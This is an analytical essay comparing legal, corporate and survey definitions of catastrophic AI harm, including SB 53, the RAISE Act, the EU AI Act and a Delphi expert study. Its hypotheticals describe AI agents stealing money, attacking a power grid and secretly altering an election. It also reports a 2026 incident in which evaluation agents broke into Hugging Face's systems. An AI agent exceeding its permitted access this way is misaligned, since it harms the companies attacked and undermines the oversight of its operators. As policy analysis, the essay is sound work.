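Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives the bill's threshold, as of July 2025, as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". The harm could come from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the bill covered models that assisted in a cyberattack as well as those that conducted one. According to the analysis, the threshold was high so that the law would capture "only the most dire situations".

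By September the threshold had halved to 50 people. That month's analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists many ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. They had removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The analysis does not mention the lower threshold, and it no longer includes the sentence about dire situations. Legislators may have accepted lighter duties in exchange for a broader definition, but this is a guess.

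The other changes to the definition made it narrower. Suppose an unsupervised agent steals $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year. The $2 billion total would have met July's threshold as a scheme or course of conduct. Under the enacted law, each theft is probably a separate incident and falls far short of the threshold. The law doesn't define "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that one program running continuously is a single incident. That argument would be stronger if the thefts all happened on one night.

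The single-incident rule is practical because investigators can date an incident and count its victims. But developers can avoid the threshold if the harm is spread across many smaller incidents. The rule also excludes the accumulative catastrophes that Kasirzadeh describes, unless they end in a shock large enough to qualify on its own.

### New York and Illinois

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version of New York's RAISE Act that reached Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 differed from the final law. It prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it had stricter tests of causation than the final law. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's conduct, that conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and there was a further test of whether someone could reasonably have prevented it.

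According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to replace much of the text. Hochul signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026 (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*, 2026). The amended definition matches California's on every point discussed above, including the exclusions and the treatment of shares.

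The duties still differ in some ways. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, not 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. In the power-grid example, the developer could blame the group that launched the agent or the utility that failed to protect its controls. That argument may affect who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the model made no material contribution.

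Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same template. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, has the same single-incident requirement, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, is a yearly independent audit. Auditors check whether a large developer has met its duties and how well its internal controls work, but they do not have to estimate for themselves whether a model could kill more than 50 people.

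Three states therefore share a threshold whose most important number, 50 victims, came from a change made in California over one summer, for reasons the committee didn't record. Their agreement doesn't amount to three independent judgments that catastrophe begins above 50 victims. Fifty is still an acceptable choice, since any number in the vague range would do for a lawmaker.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

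The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets no comparable number. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the models.

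The Act's numerical thresholds apply to the model rather than to the harm it might cause. By default, a model counts as having systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of California's limit. Regulators can also consider other criteria, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, as the California committee's analyses note. They can therefore classify a widely used model as having systemic risk even if no one has described an accident it might cause.

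The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, makes the definition more concrete by requiring companies that sign its safety chapter to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three overlap with California's list, but the American laws don't include manipulation. A model that persuaded millions of people to distrust an honest election could therefore count as a systemic risk under the EU code but not as a catastrophic risk under California's law.

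The AI Act separately defines a "serious incident", and one death is enough to qualify. Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment also qualifies, as does a violation of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Disruption of critical infrastructure qualifies only if it is serious and irreversible. A blackout that ended after three weeks might not count as irreversible, but any death it caused would still make it a serious incident.

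### Company frameworks

OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm refers to "thousands" of deaths or grave injuries or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in economic damage. If those terms mean at least 2,000 people and at least $200 billion, the thresholds are about 40 and 200 times those in the state laws. Economic damage is also broader than property damage, since it can include lost business.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and since revised, used similar figures, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. It also required that an AI model directly cause the devastation and that the devastation would not have occurred without the model. The second condition is a demanding counterfactual test. If terrorists who had a 30 percent chance of succeeding without the model used it in an attack that killed 5,000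 people, it would be unclear whether the attack met the test, because nobody could establish afterwards whether they would have succeeded anyway.

Meta's 2025 framework starts from particular catastrophic outcomes, such as people with little skill becoming able to make known biological or chemical weapons. Its highest risk level applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to such an outcome. If two companies release models that each make an attack possible, neither model uniquely enables it, so neither meets this test. California's rule on public information avoids this weakness.

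In the 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind doesn't say how many deaths would count as severe harm. The company's limit on the marginal risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks is suited to deciding whether to release a model, but outsiders can't check that decision unless they know how much additional harm the company considers too much.

A company covered by SB 53 cannot rely on a higher threshold of its own. Its published framework must describe how it identifies models that could pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. That definition includes an unsupervised cyberattack that kills 500 people, which is far below OpenAI's figure for deaths. The law lets each company decide which abilities indicate that a model could do this much harm, so two companies could publish very different tests for the same 50-death threshold.

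### Weapons and aircraft

Engineers used the word "catastrophic" long before AI companies did, and for much smaller harms. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, classifies a mishap as catastrophic if it could cause a single death, permanent total disability, a loss of at least $10 million, or irreversible and significant environmental damage. The word "significant" in the last criterion sets a minimum size, which a definition based on irreversibility needs.

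In aviation, a "catastrophic failure condition" is one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Designers of large airliners must show that such failures are "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. If a type of airliner flies 10 million hours a year, a failure with that probability would happen about once a century.

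These standards use "catastrophic" for the top of a severity scale that covers one weapon or one aircraft, so they do not imply that a single death is a catastrophe for a country. Unlike the AI laws, they also pair the severity of a harm with a judgment about how probable it is allowed to be. An aircraft designer who learns that a failure is catastrophic therefore knows what probability to aim for. SB 53 requires an AI developer that finds a catastrophic risk to describe its assessment and precautions, but sets no figure for how low the remaining risk must be.

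### The power-grid attack under each threshold

The table applies each definition to the 60 deaths and $1.2 billion of property damage, assuming that a frontier model runs the agent and that nobody else is seriously injured.

| Definition | People | Money | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Yes, by damage |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes, by damage |
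| SB 53 as enacted, New York, Illinois | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes, by both |
| EU systemic risk | No figure | No figure | The risk of such attacks could |
| EU serious incident | One death | Serious harm to property | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
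| Meta, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Probably not |
| DeepMind, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Probably not |
| MIL-STD-882E | One death | At least $10 million | Yes |
| Aviation | Multiple deaths | No figure | Yes, by analogy |

Because the state laws define a risk rather than an outcome, the attack strictly qualifies only if the developer could have foreseen it. Small changes to the example also affect the result more than the table suggests. Counting only the excess harm, 42 deaths and $0.84 billion, would put the attack below both thresholds in the enacted law, though the damage would still have met SB 1047's threshold of $500 million. The enacted law does not require counting only the excess.

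Now suppose the agent attacks two cities a month apart, killing 30 people and destroying $600 million of property each time. Together, the attacks would meet the July 2025 threshold as one course of conduct, and either attack alone would have met SB 1047's. Under the enacted law, they qualify only if a court treats them as a single incident. If a member of the group had approved each of the agent's commands, they would not qualify even as a single incident.

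### How low to set the number

The first argument for a low threshold is that safety rules are most useful before the worst has happened. A developer that has to plan for 51 deaths will begin earlier than one that has to plan for thousands, and many of the same precautions help with both. Low thresholds are also easier to apply, because officials have investigated many accidents that killed about 50 people and few that killed 5,000. If accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, there will be about 100 accidents that kill at least 50 people for each one that kills at least 5,000, which gives officials far more chances to check a company's forecasts against what happened.

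In July 2025, the committee argued for a high threshold because a model can contribute to 51 deaths in many more ways than to thousands, and a safety team that has to study them all may spend less time on the worst. The concern is valid, but the list of conduct limits the problem because developers can ignore accidents that involve none of the listed behavior.

Opponents of SB 53 also complained about its burden. In a joint letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to $1 million fines for what might be paperwork errors. They also argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, since smaller companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models. But raising the threshold from 50 people to 100 would hardly reduce the paperwork, because every large developer has to publish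 a framework even if none of its models poses a catastrophic risk.

The argument from burden is much stronger when crossing the threshold stops a company from releasing a model, as it could have under SB 1047. If officials prohibit a model over a small chance of 51 deaths, people lose its benefits, which might include saving more than 51 lives. A low threshold therefore seems right for disclosure and a higher one for prohibition, although a large enough probability of 51 deaths would also justify prohibition.

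Inflation will also lower the threshold in real terms. At 3 percent inflation a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys now. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not of "catastrophic risk".

### Harms without deaths or damage

The committee's analyses of SB 53 devote several pages to dangers that the bill's threshold leaves out. They describe chatbots that out-argue people, propaganda that could undermine democratic institutions, and companies or governments that use AI to suppress dissent. They call the possible effects on work, inequality, democracy and human rights "profound". None of these effects counts toward the threshold unless it also leads to deaths, serious injuries or property damage in an incident of the listed kind. An AI agent that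 secretly changed the result of a national election without hurting anyone or damaging much property would not cause a catastrophe under the law.

SB 1047's clause about other grave harms of comparable severity might have covered the stolen election, but lawyers would have had to argue about how many deaths would be as severe as a stolen election. The same business groups objected that SB 53's whistleblower protections already relied on terms too subjective for a company to know what they covered. A general category of political harm would be even more subjective, and officials might use it against a model because they disliked its answers.

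This is a good reason to avoid vague categories, but not to leave out political harm. Legislators could name specific events, such as altering the vote count in a statewide election or disabling the courts for a month. Investigators could verify these about as easily as they could count 51 victims. Naming events would not cover a slow loss of influence over public decisions, because no single incident causes it. Lawmakers would need something closer to the European definition, which can cover harm to society without a date or a death toll but leaves regulators and companies to argue about how much harm is enough.

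## Measuring how catastrophic an outcome is

Officials could have some of these arguments in advance by agreeing on a severity scale, which describes what each level of harm looks like for deaths, money, privacy and so on. After an accident, an investigator would only have to find the description that fits. The 2026 expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a scale with five levels and ten kinds of harm. The table shows four of the ten.

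| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Localized power outage | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power outage | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression |
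| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse |

The other six are property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights and privacy. Researchers call the descriptions anchors because they tie different people's ratings to the same facts. In the instructions published with the results, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, required the experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

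By this rule, the power-grid attack is severe because its property damage falls between $100 million and $10 billion, even though its 60 deaths rate only as substantial and the city-wide outage as minor. An attack that killed 900,000 people would also be rated severe.

### What the experts estimated

The survey followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They can then correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most senior. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in AI systems' lack of transparency.

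For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels of harm to show how likely each was over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming nobody took further precautions against AI risks, and again assuming governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The table gives the panel's averages without further precautions for the five risks with the highest mean severity.

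| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. With pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

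The researchers warn against calculating the chance of at least one catastrophe as if the risks were independent, because they never asked about the combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. For 18 risks that each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, that calculation would give 85 percent. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the same attack would count twice.

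The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Their average severity scores cluster around "substantial", but they gave very different numbers of points to catastrophe, especially for risks with no history, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. The 95 percent interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1 to 27.5 percent, is for the panel's average, and individual answers varied more. When the researchers asked the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, no more than 26.8 percent of the panel picked any one risk.

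### Where the levels came from

The ten kinds of harm come from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, which other people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as a loss of privacy. They found that people who labelled real incidents agreed most often about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish soccer match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some might call this a disappointment, and others might say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress.

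Hoffmann and Frase also distinguish harm that happened from harm that could have happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, they call it a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, they still record a "harm issue", because the car could make the same mistake again. They left severity for later work, so an analyst can use their framework to record that someone was harmed but not how badly.

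*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to assign a severity level to each report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mishaps. From spot checks, Mylius estimated that the tool's grade was one or two levels away from a person's for about 20 percent of incidents. Even one level can be a large error, since the severe level in the Delphi study runs from about 100 deaths to a million. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now publishes the grades, which cover 13 kinds of harm. MIT reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The tracker grades single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up over many incidents, such as lost jobs.

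Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad for every kind of harm. The Delphi study needed the levels to be equivalent, because its experts had to compare all ten kinds of harm and use the highest level. The researchers acknowledge that the anchors may not match. For instance, permanent authoritarian rule and 1 million deaths are both in the top level, but permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

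They also changed one anchor after a trial run with six experts. The top level had begun at $10 billion in financial losses, but some risks already cause more damage than that every year, so they raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the severe level ending at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fall into no level.

The experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", but this wording does not make clear whether to add up harm from separate incidents. If AI discrimination cost $20 billion a year, the five-year total would reach the catastrophic level even though no single incident came close. At least one expert thought in annual totals and doubted that pragmatic precautions could keep the cost of biased AI models below $20 billion a year. The state laws, by contrast, count only harm from a single incident.

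The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, did not set numerical thresholds. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as one or more events in which an AI system directly or indirectly injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. Its definition of a serious incident follows the EU's AI Act, so a single death is enough to make an incident serious. Its definition of a disaster is adapted from the United Nations' definition, which refers to a community's capacity to cope. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses count as hazards.

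Governments can adopt these definitions without agreeing how many dollars are equivalent to a death, and each can decide what "serious" means. But a misdiagnosis that kills one patient and an attack that kills 900 people can both be serious incidents. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD post about the definitions, lists other dimensions of harm, including its geographic scale, whether it could recur and whether anyone can reverse it. The definitions don't include a way to combine these dimensions into a grade.

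### Levels are not amounts

All these scales are ordinal, which means they rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. We can use them to count severe incidents or estimate the chance of one, but we can't add their levels, because two minor incidents at level 2 do not amount to a severe one at level 4.

Averages have the same problem. Suppose one risk is certain to cause harm at level 3, and another is equally likely to cause harm at level 1 or level 5. Both average 3. If the harm is deaths, the first kills at most 99 people, while the second has a 50 percent chance of killing more than a million.

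The Delphi study's mean severity scores are averages of this kind. Dangerous capabilities and false information score almost the same, at 3.49 and 3.44, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities were much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophic harm is a better statistic because it depends only on where the top level begins. But we still can't calculate the expected number of deaths from it, since the top level includes everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction.

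Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, tried to design a measure that needs only an order. They argue that people can agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing on how much worse. Their method ranks the groups that AI incidents affect, such as users, workers and vulnerable people, by the severity of the harm each could suffer. For each kind of harm, they work out what share of incidents fell on each group, plot the cumulative shares against the ranks, and measure the area under the curve. If the shares add up to 1 and straight lines join the points, the area for *M* groups is:

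AIH = (average rank − 1/2) / *M*

The measure is therefore equivalent to the average rank. Vei and colleagues note that it is a linear transformation of an older index based on average ranks. But averaging treats the ranks as equally spaced. With three groups, a harm that always falls on the middle group scores 0.5, and so does one that falls half the time on the lowest group and half on the highest. Whether these harms are equally bad depends on the distances between the ranks, which the method was meant to avoid using.

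The measure also ranks groups rather than injuries, so a bruise and a death count the same if they happen to people in the same group. Vei and colleagues applied it to 816 incident annotations, and political and physical harms came out highest. They report that the results held up when they changed the order of the groups or introduced labelling errors. This gives some protection against careless labelling, but the measure still leaves out how badly each person was hurt.

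### Dollars per death

When a definition has one threshold for people and another for money, dividing the money threshold by the people threshold gives the amount of money the definition implicitly treats as equivalent to one person.

| Thresholds | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, read as at least 2,000 people and $200 billion | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |
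| California, New York and Illinois | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Barrett and colleagues | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, upper figures | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Delphi study, start of severe | 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
| Delphi study, start of catastrophic | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

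The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million in 2023. This value is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

The state laws' rate of $20 million is higher than this, even though it also counts people who are injured and survive. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, an incident that seriously injured 50 people and killed nobody would be equivalent to five deaths, and the implied rate would be $200 million per death.

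Bostrom and Cirkovic's rate is about a thirteenth of the official American value. Part of the difference might be reasonable for a worldwide disaster, because people in poorer countries can pay less to avoid risks. But a poor person loses as much by dying as a rich one. Economists have a practical reason to use different values in different countries when each country is spending its own money. That reason doesn't apply to judging how bad a global disaster was.

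The Delphi study's rate for catastrophes is much lower, at $100,000 per death. It would have been $10,000 if the top level had still begun at $10 billion. At the official American value, $100 billion equals about 7,600 deaths, but the study's scale rates a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic and 7,600 deaths as only severe. When the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, some may have been thinking of a million deaths and others of a very expensive cyberattack. The researchers recognize that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

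A legislator who writes "50 people or $1 billion" may want two separate tests, either of which is serious enough to require a company's attention, without intending the implied rate as the price of a life. But someone who uses the same thresholds to rank disasters is treating 50 victims and $1 billion as equally bad, and should be able to defend that.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

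The break-in damaged the security of a company's systems. A break-in of this kind doesn't physically injure anyone by itself, so its physical harm is negligible on the Delphi scale. Its financial grade depends on how much the company and its customers spent on investigation and repairs. A total of $500,000 would be minor, $5 million would be substantial, and only a total above $100 million would be severe. The break-in is an AI incident under Perset and Aranda's definitions, which count financial and reputational harm to organizations as harm to property.

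The other case, also from 2026, is the access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Privacy is the main concern, and the grade depends on how many people's records were exposed. A breach of identifiable data is minor if it affects up to 1,000 people, substantial up to a million and severe beyond that. If the access exposed no records, it would be negligible by this standard.

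The Hugging Face attack drew much stronger reactions than its grade would suggest. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), and in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*).

These reactions make sense if the attack mattered mainly as a sign of what such agents might do elsewhere. Using Hoffmann and Frase's distinction, an analyst could record the break-in as a harm event with a low grade, and separately record the risk of similar agents breaking into a hospital or a power company as a harm issue. A single severity grade would either leave out that risk or exaggerate the damage.

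No authority appears to have graded the severity of either event. A Senate investigation can establish what happened, but it doesn't rate how severe it was.

### Harms that have not happened

No AI system has caused a million deaths, so researchers can't estimate the chance of such a disaster by counting earlier ones. The absence of disasters is also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 26 percent every year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of going ten years without one. The ten-year record would also cover older systems that developers had since replaced with more capable ones.

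Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. In a capability test, they give a model tasks that someone would have to complete to cause great harm, such as finding a way into a protected network. A good result is fairly direct evidence that the model can do those tasks. To get from there to an estimate of deaths, we need several further inferences:

- **From the test to real conditions.** A test usually has a clear goal and a known solution, whereas a real target may have defenders who respond. The error can also go the other way, because testers may fail to find the instructions or tools that bring out a model's full ability.
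- **From the model's ability to a person's.** A model may answer questions about laboratory work correctly without helping a novice do it. Uplift trials address this gap, but they are slow and soon out of date.
- **From ability to an attempt.** Tests provide no information about how many people want to cause mass deaths, or how many of them would try.
- **From an attempt to its consequences.** The death toll depends on hospitals, police, backup systems and luck.

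If the estimate for each of these four steps could be three times too high or too low, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. A model's failure on a test can be more informative than a success, because if the model really can't do an essential task, the later steps don't matter. This holds only if the testers tried hard enough and no other tool could do the task.

Scenario estimates cover the whole chain at once. Experts imagine how a disaster might unfold and judge its probability or cost, as in the Delphi study and Apollo Research's work on loss of control. Nobody can check their estimates against past cases. Vivid scenarios can also seem more likely than they are, and experts may underrate gradual ones because they are harder to picture.

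The results also depend on which experts are chosen. The Delphi researchers selected people for their knowledge of AI risks rather than their forecasting record, and some of the panel had volunteered. They note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Although panelists can correct misunderstandings by seeing one another's reasons, this doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

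The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent when the experts assumed pragmatic precautions. The researchers did not specify the precautions, because they worried that a figure such as a share of national income would mean little even to experts. One expert may have imagined stricter testing and another an international treaty, so a government can't use the difference to estimate what any particular policy would achieve.

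Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, while the Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a chance at least 60 times as high. Much of this gap may come from the definitions, since the tournaments counted only events that killed more than 800 million people. An outcome could reach the Delphi panel's top level with a million deaths, or with a loss of $100 billion and no deaths.
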